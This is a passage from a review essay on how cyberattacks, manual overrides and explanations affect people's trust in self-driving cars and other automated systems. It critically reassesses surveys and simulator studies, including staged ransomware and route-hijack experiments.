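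*America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports similar figures from a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. About 25% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. The share was nearly 72% among people who had ridden in one and 21% among those who had not. Riding may make people more comfortable, but comfortable people are also more likely to choose to ride, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

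The same survey has the best recent evidence on control. Three in four respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Only about one in five trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable.

People who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport, but just as likely to want manual control. If people wanted control only because they distrusted the driving, the more trusting group should have wanted it less. The result fits better with the idea that people see an override as part of what makes the whole vehicle acceptable, even when they think it drives well.

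The wording probably raised the figure, though, because people who read "if something goes wrong" will imagine the situation in which they would most want to intervene. The question also covered only one form of behavioural control, taking over the driving, which would be useless to a passenger who can't drive. And the answers don't show that manual control would make anyone safer, since a startled passenger might handle an emergency worse than the car would.

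People seem much more worried about hacking when asked how much it concerns them than when asked to name their biggest concern. In an older US survey by Sivak and colleagues, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, 33% of respondents were extremely concerned that someone could hack self-driving vehicles to cause crashes. In GWI's *Autonomous vehicles*, a market-research article with figures for 2025, only 9% named cybersecurity as their biggest concern about such vehicles. Another 9% named the loss of personal control or of the enjoyment of driving, and 36% named safety and reliability.

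The surveys differ in date and sample, but the form of the question could explain much of the gap. Someone can be extremely concerned about hacking and still worry more about ordinary crashes. The categories also overlap, since a person who fears that hackers will cause a crash could choose "safety and reliability". Some of the 91% who didn't choose security may therefore still be concerned about it. The 9% who chose control include people who simply like driving, so that figure doesn't measure how many people want to be able to override a machine.

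Sivak's survey is unusual in connecting control with tamper resistance. Respondents worried more about hacking in self-driving vehicles without controls for a human driver than in those with them. They seem to have regarded manual controls as a defence against hackers. As with the stop button, this view is justified only if the controls work independently of the main computer.

According to *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov), the market-research company J.D. Power found that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, while its index of confidence in the technology had not changed. This shows that public understanding can improve without a matching rise in trust. It is at most weak evidence that explanations fail to build trust, because knowing a definition is very different from receiving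 an explanation of what a car is doing.

In a 2026 US poll described in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 19% chose robotaxis when they were the cheaper option, and 48% preferred to pay more for a human driver. When robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed safe, 32% said they would still choose a human. Some may not have believed the guarantee. Others may have had reasons unrelated to safety, such as concern for drivers' jobs or a wish for company, and better control or data integrity would not change their answer.

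### What importance ratings can't show

People surveyed about what matters to them in an AI system tend to say that nearly everything does. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree programmes to rate 12 aspects of AI systems, six on explainability and six on controllability. The survey covered recommender systems, which suggest things such as learning materials, rather than machines that act on the physical world. Drzyzga had presented the results at a conference in 2023.

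Ten of the 12 aspects had a median rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. An explanation of the criteria behind a result had the highest median, 5. The lowest, 3, was for the result matching the student's self-assessment, an aspect that 26 students declined to judge. Most of the controllability items were about adjusting a recommendation, for example by setting preferences or adding information. The item closest to an override was being able to return to the original state after changing the settings.

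These students may not have valued explanation and control equally, even though the medians are the same, because a median hides most of the differences between answers. Suppose that 100 people rate two features. For one feature, 49 people answer 1 and 51 answer 4; for the other, 51 answer 4 and 49 answer 5. Both medians are 4, but the averages are 2.53 and 4.49. Drzyzga reports that opinions were often widely spread, so equal medians may hide real disagreement.

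A more basic problem is that respondents give up nothing by rating a feature highly. A student can call all 12 features important, but an engineer with a limited budget has to choose among them. Surveys on support for regulation have the same problem. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) describes a 2026 poll by an advocacy group in which 80–83% of respondents in Austin, Dallas and Houston wanted companies to report every collision involving an autonomous vehicle, and 72–79% supported mandatory fines. The poll shows that few people object to these measures, but not what respondents would pay or give up to get them.

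Data integrity would very likely score even higher in such a survey, since hardly anyone would say it is acceptable for a taxi to run on falsified readings. But respondents could give it a 5 without having thought about integrity before, being able to recognise a breach of it, or being willing to pay a dollar more per ride for better protection. Better evidence would come from asking people to choose, for example, between a taxi with a stop button and one with certified software at the same price.

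None of these surveys includes a ranking of control, data integrity and tamper protection against explanation, and no survey that does has been found. The closest alternative is *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024), a study of the reasons people give in their own words. Inie showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of imaginary AI products, including a driverless bus and truck. They chose the product they would trust more in each pair and could explain why, and Inie analysed about 3,000 of their comments.

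Inie found four main lines of reasoning. Some people trusted a system more if a human was in charge, and some if experts could question and explain its output. Others were cautious about any use of AI because of its risks, and some thought many real problems were too messy for computers. People brought up both control and explanation without being given them as options. She deliberately did not count how many people held each view, so her study can't show which of the two mattered more.

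The wish for a human in charge was especially clear in the comments on driverless vehicles. Many people preferred the bus to the truck because they assumed the bus would still have a driver, although its description mentioned none.

People raised security mostly as a concern about privacy, surveillance and leaked data, which involve who can read information rather than whether someone has changed it. The factors that Inie lists for judging a system do not include altered readings or tampering. People may leave these out because they care less about them, or because nothing in a short product description brings them to mind.

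## Experiments that simulate an attack

People who seldom mention tampering in a survey may still react strongly when they see it happen. Researchers test this by staging attacks on automated cars in driving simulators and animated videos. Trust fell in most of these experiments, but it is hard to tell whether it fell because somebody had attacked the car or only because something had gone wrong.

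### Ransomware on the motorway

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared an attack with a malfunction. At Coventry University, 37 drivers completed three 12-minute simulated trips in varying order. On the motorway, the car steered, braked and overtook by itself while the driver worked on a word-search puzzle. The car never prompted the drivers to take over, but they could at any time by turning the wheel, pressing a pedal or tapping an icon.

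One trip was uneventful. On another, the turn signals failed to come on while the car was overtaking, and nothing alerted the driver. On the remaining trip, ransomware (malicious software that locks data or a device until the victim pays) appeared on the central screen as the car began to overtake. The message addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect personal data that the driver had typed into the same screen at the start of the experiment. The car drove just as well during the attack as before it.

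Trust ratings for the three trips did not differ significantly (p = 0.418), and scores on Körber's questionnaire were similar before and after the study. Nobody took over on the uneventful trip. Six drivers took over after the silent failure and nine after the ransomware, also not a significant difference. The two events differed clearly on only one measure of trust, whether drivers went back to their puzzle, which 32 did after the silent failure and 24 after the ransomware (p = 0.017).

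The takeover result is weak evidence either way because the study was small. The simulator failed to record some of the 37 drivers' trips, so the rates were 6 out of 32 (19%) and 9 out of 33 (27%). If these were the true rates, a study with a separate group for each event would need about 380 drivers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Payre and colleagues needed fewer because each driver experienced both events, but 37 was very probably still too few.

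The order of the trips may also have hidden an effect on the ratings. If the orders were evenly spread, two-thirds of the drivers had experienced a failure before they took the uneventful trip. Any distrust they carried over would have lowered their ratings for that trip and made the attack look less harmful by comparison.

Payre and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ransomware harmed trust more than the silent failure did, partly because drivers who took over reported lower trust than drivers who did not. But this difference appeared after both events, and drivers who trust automation less to begin with may be quicker to take over whatever happens.

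Drivers who took over after the ransomware message appeared steered much less steadily than the automation, and one crashed about four seconds after seeing the message and taking control. The attack had not affected the driving, so they would have been safer leaving the automation on, but they had no way of knowing that.

### What drivers made of the message

Some drivers did not realise that they were under attack. Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022), in *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, analysed what the same 37 drivers wrote about the ransomware. Some recognised a hack or a ransom demand, while others described spam or a glitch in the display. A few said that the hacking hadn't felt real. The analysis groups the answers by theme but doesn't count how many drivers gave each, so the share who believed in the attack is unknown. If that share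 was small, the average ratings understate how an attack affects people who recognise one.

The drivers worried less about their personal data than about whether the car would keep driving safely and whether they could take back control. One asked whether the tablet or the automated driving system had been hacked. Another was unsure whether the system might conflict with an attempt to take over. Payre and colleagues suggest a warning system, independent of the hacked screen, that tells drivers what state the car is in. Like a stop button with its own circuit, it could still work when the main system is compromised.

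*Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (2025) studied 45 people in a simulator of a more highly automated car, whose driver does not have to watch the road. It examined awareness of the road, gaze, response time and mental workload rather than trust. People who were busy with another task were less aware of road conditions and responded later to an attack, especially if they had two tasks to do. Some drivers who leave the automation on after an attack may therefore not have taken in what happened. This could apply to the Coventry drivers, who all had a puzzle in front of them.

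### A driverless taxi under attack

Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, studied passengers who could not drive the car. Fifty participants sat in the front passenger seat of a simulated driverless taxi and used a tablet to start the ride, follow its progress and, if necessary, send an SOS. Each took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes through a virtual Coventry, in varying order.

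One ride was normal. In what the researchers call a passive attack, the taxi took an unauthorised route without telling the passenger. In the active attack, the tablet froze and displayed a demand for payment to resume the trip. After each ride, the passengers answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
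| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks reduced trust significantly, but the 0.17-point gap between them was not significant. Alam and colleagues infer that once something has damaged trust, a more severe attack does little further harm in the short term. That may be right, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the gap of about zero to 0.4 points, so the data are also compatible with a real difference. Perceived safety, confidence in privacy and willingness to use the service were all significantly lower after the ransomware than after the changed route.

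The paper's F values, which compare the differences between the rides with the remaining scatter in people's ratings, are inconsistent. The text gives 31.74 for trust and 69.54 for privacy, but the table gives 60.53 for trust and 31.74 for privacy. The published averages and standard deviations support the text, because they imply an F of at least about 38 for privacy, no matter how each person's three ratings were related, so 31.74 cannot be the privacy value. If 31.74 is the value for trust, the type of ride accounts for about 39% of the variation within people's trust ratings; with 60.53, it would account for 55%. All of these values are highly significant, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that trust fell.

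Trust ratings fell in the taxi study but not in the motorway study, although both used versions of the same scale. Control may explain the difference, since the Coventry drivers could take the wheel whenever they liked, whereas the taxi passengers could do little except ask for help. But the taxi's ransomware also interrupted the trip, while the motorway ransomware did not, and the two samples were different. Of the taxi passengers, 62% were aged 20 to 30, and 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate. A fair test of control would use the same attack on the same ride, with and without an override.

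### How far the damage spreads

In both Coventry studies, people may have misread what they saw. Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, avoided this by telling participants that an attack had taken place. In their first online experiment, 163 adults in the UK read a review of a self-driving car called Vehicle X and then watched an animation of a journey in it. The car came up behind a bus five times and overtook when it was safe. The fifth time, a warning sounded and the dashboard began to flash and move strangely. Participants then learned that a cyber attack had caused this, though not what kind, and read about the company's response.

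On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust in Vehicle X dropped from 79.74 after the review to 34.20 at the end, and trust in the company dropped from 69.64 to 33.23. These drops are very large, but they started from a high point. Before reading the review, the same people had rated their trust in self-driving cars in general at only 36.64, so the attack left them trusting Vehicle X about as much as they had first trusted self-driving cars in general.

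Participants' general attitudes to self-driving cars changed much less. Their average likelihood of using any self-driving car fell from 49.77 to 42.57, and their general trust in such cars rose slightly, from 36.64 to 41.10. In a second round of experiments, with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan, trust in Vehicle X fell similarly, from 76.24 to 32.22 in the UK and from 65.79 to 35.68 in Japan.

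In Lee and See's terms, this loss of trust was fairly specific, since it was limited to one car and its maker. Whether it was well calibrated depends on facts the participants didn't have. There was little reason to trust other cars less if the weakness was unique to Vehicle X, but the attack was a reason to trust them all less if Vehicle X's software came from a supplier that also served its competitors.

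Participants blamed the company for an attack that somebody else had carried out. In the first experiment, their average agreement that the company was "most to blame" ranged from 52 to 77 out of 100, depending on what they had read about it. One participant wrote that the company had gone from "competent" to "negligent" in their eyes. People seem to have treated the attack partly as evidence of how well the company did its job.

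Many participants had not thought about security beforehand. In the first experiment, they ranked "cyber" last among ten desirable features of a car, below design. When Marcinkiewicz and colleagues added a short definition in the second round, "cyber" rose to fifth place in both countries. The low ranking apparently reflected confusion about the word more than indifference to being hacked.

### The claim that most people would never ride again

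The University of New South Wales article *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* makes a much stronger claim, that most of the people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. The article announces a talk by Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University and the last-named author of *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*. In it, Morgan says only that "a lot of people" would never get in one again.

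UNSW acknowledges that the research used videos and driving simulations, and cites a paper that was then under review. *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* has the same seven authors and is probably the published version. The article also mentions emerging evidence from Australia, but gives no figures for it and no percentage for the claim as a whole.

The published experiments do not report how many people would never ride again. Participants marked a point on a line between "Would not use" (0) and "Would use all the time" (100). In the first experiment, the average afterwards was 42.57 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 32.53. These two numbers limit how many people can have chosen zero. If a fraction p of them did, the standard deviation must be at least:

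42.57 × √(p / (1 − p))

If half the participants had answered zero, the standard deviation would have been at least 42.57. It was 32.53, which means that at most about 37% answered zero. So most participants in that experiment did not rule out self-driving cars altogether. The question was about any self-driving car, though, so more of them may have ruled out Vehicle X itself.

"Never" is also a prediction about years of behaviour, based on an experiment that took 20 to 30 minutes. Most participants had presumably never ridden in a self-driving car, and nobody in the animation was hurt. A real attack that injured passengers could do far more damage than these figures suggest, or people could forget a minor one within months. Morgan's advice to give passengers something like an airline safety briefing is reasonable whether or not the claim is true.

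### Winning trust back after an attack

In *The Impact of Cybersecurity Attacks on Human Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Operations* (Lim, Prendez, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), the trust of 40 participants fell after a simulated attack and was still lower after a further drive without faults. News of a security fix did not significantly repair it. The study was small enough to have missed a modest effect, but the news clearly didn't restore trust to its earlier level.

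Marcinkiewicz and colleagues found that a company's response to an attack affects trust. Half of their participants read that the company had carried out its recovery plan, isolated the incident, reported it promptly and offered customers compensation. The other half read that it had done none of these things. In the first experiment, final trust in Vehicle X averaged between 39 and 49 in the groups that read about a good response, and between 23 and 26 in the others. The gap was wider for trust in the company, which averaged between 44 and 54 in the good-response groups and between 16 and 21 in the others.

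These results don't establish that a good response repairs trust. Every participant read about either a good response or a bad one, and there was no comparison group that read about neither, so the gap could come from the good response raising trust, the bad one lowering it further, or both. Even after a good response, trust in Vehicle X stayed far below its starting level of about 80, consistent with Lim and colleagues' findings.

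A good cybersecurity rating before the attack did little to protect trust. The review of Vehicle X included a star rating for its readiness to deal with cyber attacks, and in the first experiment this rating had no significant effect on trust after the attack. In the second round, where participants had read what "cyber" meant, those who had seen a high rating trusted Vehicle X about 6 points more immediately after the attack than those who had seen a low one. This difference was small compared with the fall in trust of 30 to 44 points over the whole experiment.

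Of the four statements participants read about the company's response, only the one about isolating the incident had much bearing on whether the car's software was now safe. Compensation and prompt reporting are some evidence of the company's honesty and competence, but a company can compensate its customers while an intruder still has access to its cars. When the four statements together led people to trust the vehicle itself more, some of that extra trust was probably based on evidence about the company rather than the car.

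### Does malice do more harm than an ordinary fault?

A comparison between attacks and malfunctions should change only the cause. In the motorway study, the malfunction was also silent while the attack was conspicuous. Of the six drivers who took over after the turn signals failed, only one reported noticing the missing signals. The other five must have had some other reason for taking over, so the figures of six and nine are weak evidence of how reactions to a fault differ from reactions to an attack.

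The puzzle result has the same weakness. Payre and colleagues propose that returning to a side task could measure trust, but a message with the driver's name on it would interrupt a puzzle whatever it said. Even a routine service notice might have kept some drivers from their word search. To separate the effect of malice from that of a visible message, the researchers would have needed to test a malfunction that also displayed a message on the screen.

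Both abnormal rides in the taxi study were attacks, so the study has no ride in which the taxi changed its route for an innocent reason, such as a faulty map or a closed road. The taxi didn't explain its new route, so passengers may not have known that they were under attack. Any unexplained detour might have caused the same fall in trust, from 3.42 to 2.79.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) offers a useful comparison with an ordinary fault. Forty drivers watched YouTube videos in a simulated car that drove itself along a highway. On one drive of about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for around 20 seconds. The researchers asked the drivers eight times during the drive to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Trust fell by an average of 31% when the swerves came early in the drive and 35% when they came late, but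 the difference was not significant.

The studies can be arranged by the cause of the problem and by how people came to notice it:

| What people could notice | Ordinary fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Payre and colleagues: turn signals fail | None of these studies |
| The car's movements | Ebinger and colleagues: car swerves | Alam and colleagues: taxi changes route |
| A message or a disturbed display | None of these studies | Payre and colleagues, Alam and colleagues: ransomware; Marcinkiewicz and colleagues: dashboard fails |

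Only the middle row contains both a fault and an attack, and they come from different experiments. They also differ in danger, because drifting into another lane at motorway speed is far more frightening than taking an unexpected turn. Danger alone can have a large effect on trust. On another drive, which involved no attack, Ebinger and colleagues combined heavy rain, slight swerves within the lane and the threat of losing money for poor performance. Average trust was 3.77, compared with 5.72 on a calm, sunny drive.

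Comparing the percentage falls across studies doesn't show whether attacks reduce trust more than ordinary faults do. The swerves, an ordinary fault, reduced trust by 31–35%. In the taxi, average trust fell by 18% after the changed route and 23% after the ransomware, while trust in Vehicle X fell by 57%. The fault thus appears worse than two of the attacks and milder than the third, but the scales alone could produce much of this pattern. The taxi study's scale started at 1, so trust could not have fallen by more than 71% from its starting point of 3.42. On the scale for Vehicle X, it could have fallen by 100%.

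The Vehicle X animation could be used for a cleaner test, because participants saw a dashboard go wrong and learned the cause only afterwards. Researchers could tell half of them that an attacker was responsible and the other half that a component had failed. Both groups would see the same animation, so any difference in trust would come from the explanation.

There are reasons to expect either result. An attack may be a worse sign for the future than a worn-out part, because an attacker can choose the worst moment, adapt to defences and strike many cars at once. But people can be angry with a hacker without thinking that the company wishes them harm, whereas they have nobody else to blame for a fault in the car's design. The blame ratings for Vehicle X suggest that many people hold the company responsible for an attack anyway, which would make the attack look much like a failure of the company's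 competence.

Attacks and faults may differ most in how trust recovers afterwards. In the group of 20 drivers who experienced the swerves early, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and Ebinger and colleagues report that it recovered fully during the rest of the drive, which lasted about ten minutes. After the simulated attack by Lim and colleagues, a faultless drive was not enough to restore trust. The two studies used different methods, and 20 drivers are too few to rule out a small lasting loss of trust, so this contrast is only suggestive.

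If it is real, it needn't mean that people are irrational about hackers, because a smooth drive is good evidence that a car has stopped swerving but very poor evidence that an intruder has gone. Suppose that after either event, the odds are even that the problem is still there. If a persisting swerving fault has an 80% chance of appearing within ten minutes, ten clean minutes multiply the odds that it remains by 0.2, from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 5. If an intruder who still has access interferes with only one ride in a hundred, a clean ride multiplies the odds by 0.99, which leaves them almost unchanged. News of a security fix would be better evidence that the intruder has gone, but only if passengers had some reason to believe that the fix had worked.

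## Experiments on control and on explanation

Experiments without an attack can isolate the effect of control on trust by varying only how far people can adjust or override a machine. Comparing the motorway and taxi studies can't show this effect.

### Adjusting a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked why people reject algorithms that they know to be imperfect. Their task was forecasting and involved no physical machine. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to estimate how the student had ranked on a maths test. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and most had to choose in advance whether the bonus would depend on their own estimates or a statistical model's. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

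In a university laboratory study of 288 people, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half the forecasts. In a second study, of 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts. The share was 71% with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5, and 68% with up to 2.

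Adjusting the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles could at best cut its average error from 17.5 to 15.5, and only if the person guessed the right direction every time. Yet this option attracted nearly as many people as an adjustment of 10 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. The option to adjust also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts, so the wish for control wasn't specific to algorithms.

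People who chose the model relied on it, but it is less clear that they thought better of it. In these two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its error. This fits Mayer and colleagues' argument that control can produce cooperation without trust.

A third study, with 818 people, suggests that being able to adjust a model's forecasts may improve people's opinion of the model once they have used it. Participants made ten forecasts with the model and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the first ten, 30% chose to use the model's forecasts unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had not. The people who could adjust forecasts also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. But those who couldn't had made no forecasts of their own, so they never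 received a score that might have lowered their opinion of their own judgement.

Forecasters can take their time, and a bad adjustment costs them a few dollars at most. The same preference might be weaker or stronger in a driverless taxi, where a passenger may have two seconds to act and much more to lose.

### Taking over a simulated car

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, tested an override. Nineteen students each took 16 three-minute trips in a simulator that tilts and rotates like a car. Every trip included four hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. On half the trips, the students could switch between automated and manual driving at any time by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. On the other half, the wheel and pedals had no effect. The students used the same buttons to raise or lower their trust rating, from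 1 to 5, while the car was driving itself.

Average trust was 3.39 with the override and 3.34 without it (p = 0.64). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.3 points for the difference, so the override is unlikely to have a large benefit but could have a modest one. The car's alarm had a clearer effect, with trust averaging 3.51 when it sounded at every hazard and 3.18 when it never sounded.

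The way the simulator recorded trust may have hidden some of the override's effect. Each rating started at 3, so students who didn't press the buttons pulled both averages towards 3. When a student took over, the simulator set the rating to zero. Including those zeros in the averages would understate trust on trips with the override, but excluding them would omit the moments when students probably trusted the car least.

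Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, had a much larger sample of 324 people use a simulated smart home online. They staged conflicts in which the home acted against the user, for instance by turning off a light the user had just turned on. They also varied the level of automation. At the highest level the home acted by itself, and at a lower one it suggested actions that the user could accept or change.

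Conflicts reduced trust more at higher levels of automation. One possible explanation is that people value control most when a machine is working against them, which would make control especially important during an attack. Another is that users at the lower levels kept more of their trust because less went wrong, since a home that only suggests turning off the light leaves it on.

How much control people want to keep also depends on the situation. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine being at the wheel of an automated car. In one scenario, another car merged dangerously on a highway. In the other, their own car slowed on an empty street before a school hidden behind trees came into view. After each scenario, participants chose what to do, from checking their phone to taking over, and the researchers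 converted the answer into a level of autonomy from 0 to 3.

People who trusted the car more accepted more autonomy from it (r = 0.58). Their trust in one scenario also predicted their trust in the other (r = 0.58), but the autonomy they accepted in one did not predict the autonomy they accepted in the other (r = −0.002). So a person whose trust in the car is steady might still take over on the highway and let it drive in the suburbs. One participant thought the car was behaving correctly but wrote, "I would be happier that I can take over if necessary." This resembles the wish for manual control among survey respondents who had ridden in self-driving cars. The analysis is preliminary, though, and nobody had to take over a real car.

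### Feeling in control and being in control

Drivers may feel more or less in control than they are. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured both drivers' sense of control and their ability to prevent a crash. In a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset, 24 people repeatedly overtook other vehicles on a rural road. The car kept a constant 50 km/h and helped with the steering. On every automated trip, it silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit him if the driver had done nothing.

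The experiment compared two ways of sharing the steering wheel:

- Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver can feel what the automation is trying to do.
- Under traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force (0.2 newton metres). It then gives way completely, and starts to take the wheel back once the driver has eased off for more than a second.

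Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, and their minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer (p = 0.03). The software used a different signal to detect the driver's reaction in each mode, which might explain some of the difference in reaction time. It can't explain the longer time to collision, because the software calculated that the same way in both modes.

Contrary to their expectation, George and colleagues found that drivers who reacted more slowly agreed more strongly that they had sufficient control (p = 0.01). Perhaps drivers who were uneasy about the car watched it more closely and so noticed the danger sooner. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary because they tested only 24 young adults from one university. Still, asking drivers how much control they feel seems a poor way to find out whether they could prevent a crash.

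Research on robots that help people with physical tasks has found a similar conflict. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) studied systems that combine a person's commands with the robot's own. Giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's surroundings. Some participants in earlier research had preferred to operate a robot directly even though they got worse results.

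The forecasters who could move an estimate by only 2 percentiles were in the reverse position. They had very little real control, but it held most of the appeal of having more. A stop button connected to nothing would be the extreme case, because it would give the user no control at all.

### When somebody else holds the controls

The power to override a machine often belongs to someone other than its user. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. Their sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted autonomously. They cared more about agency as tasks became riskier. Their choice between a robot they had programmed and one that someone else operated remotely depended on whether they trusted the operator. The sample was small and narrow, with 18 women and 3 men, all under 35.

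A remote operator who can stop a taxi gives behavioural control to the company but not to the passenger. Inie's respondents liked the idea of a human in charge of a bus, which is compatible with these results, because a passenger can feel safer when a trained person is watching and still feel that she has less say in what happens. She also has to trust the operator and the communication channel that carries the operator's commands.

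Supervision also makes field studies harder to interpret. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) reports eight studies in Germany in which a total of 144 participants experienced an automated shuttle or car. German law required a safety operator, who could take over the car by pressing a button. Participants were therefore judging a vehicle with a human supervisor, and they might have answered differently if they had been alone in it.

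### How much explanations add

Most of the evidence on explanation comes from software that gives advice or makes decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), though they give the figure as 0.194 elsewhere in the paper. They call the relationship both "moderate" and "weak", but it is weak by the thresholds they cite. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, calculated by squaring the correlation.

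The correlation varies widely around this average from study to study. The underlying correlations have a variance of 0.009 (a standard deviation of about 0.095). If they are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. The connection between explainability and trust would then range from almost none to moderate, depending on the setting.

The analysis also pools very different studies, some on the design of on-screen explanations and others on data governance and ethics. A correlation can arise because an explanation persuades people, or because people who already like a system also say it explains itself well. A positive correlation shows only that trust was higher, not that it was better calibrated.

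Sunny (2025) reports a much larger benefit in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*. Participants reviewed loan applications with two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 when people could question the system. But only 15 people took part, so each average comes from about four people, and one unusually trusting person could change it considerably.

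Participants were also more willing to accept the less accurate system if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If that result is reliable, the explanations raised trust in the system beyond what its accuracy justified. Being able to question an explanation also gives people an active role, so part of the effect may have come from a feeling of control.

Explanations may also help preserve trust in physical machines. Halvachi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which a robot's unexpected behaviour damaged trust less when the robot explained its decisions.

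In another recent experiment, explanations had little effect. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gave 104 people written descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read no explanation of what the machine did, one read a full explanation, and one read a contrastive explanation, which covers only why the machine did one thing instead of another. For a robot that uses its own staff card to fetch coffee, a full explanation might include six facts, including that a colleague was out of her office. A contrastive explanation of why it didn't borrow somebody else's card needs only two facts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

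| Explanation | Pancake robot: median trust | Rescue drone: median trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Full | 3.00 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.00 |
| Contrastive | 3.50 | 3.67 |

The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in both orders. Neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation, although contrastive explanations produced significantly more than full ones. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust.

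Winikoff's study was too small to contradict Atf and Lewis. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time takes about 100 people per group, and the study had about 35 per group.

### Can control and explanation be compared?

Converting the results to standard deviations gives a rough common scale. For the forecasting studies, this means turning percentages into odds. The odds of choosing the model rose from 0.32/0.68 to 0.76/0.24, a ratio of about 6.7. A standard conversion then gives:

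ln(6.7) × √3/π ≈ 1.05

| What changed | What researchers measured | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts adjustable by up to 10 percentiles (Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory) | Choice of the model | 1.05 |
| Forecasts adjustable by up to 2 percentiles (Dietvorst and colleagues, online) | Choice of the model | 0.5 |
| Driver can take over (Sheng and colleagues) | Trust rating | 0.07 |
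| Hazard alarm works (Sheng and colleagues) | Trust rating | 0.4 |
| More explainability (Atf and Lewis) | Trust, measured in various ways | 0.4 |
| Good instead of bad performance in a story (McGrath and colleagues) | Trust score | 1.6 |

Control appears either to be more than twice as effective as explanation or to have almost no effect, depending on the row. Researchers measured the large effects of control in people's choices and the tiny one in their ratings, and people can rely on a machine more without trusting it more.

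The size of an effect also depends on how much researchers vary the factor they are testing. In the last row, comparing a good performance with a slightly better one would have produced a smaller difference. The table is therefore weak evidence that performance matters four times as much as explanation, though it gives no reason to think explanation matters more.

None of these experiments varied control and explanation independently. Tanevska and colleagues came close by varying how much information the car displayed and recording how much control participants kept. But participants chose their own level of control, so the connection between control and trust could have arisen because either one influenced the other. Tanevska and colleagues report that the amount of information also influenced trust, but they give no figures.

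A direct comparison needs four groups on the same ride, with a stop button, an explanation, both or neither. Suppose average trust was 3.0 with neither and 3.2 with either one alone. If their effects simply added up, trust with both would be 3.4. A result of 3.8 would suggest that each makes the other more useful, for example because the explanation tells passengers when to press the button. A result of 3.2 would suggest that either one is enough. Without the group that has both, researchers can't tell these cases apart, and a company can't know whether adding explanations to a taxi with a stop button is worthwhile.

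### When an override makes things worse

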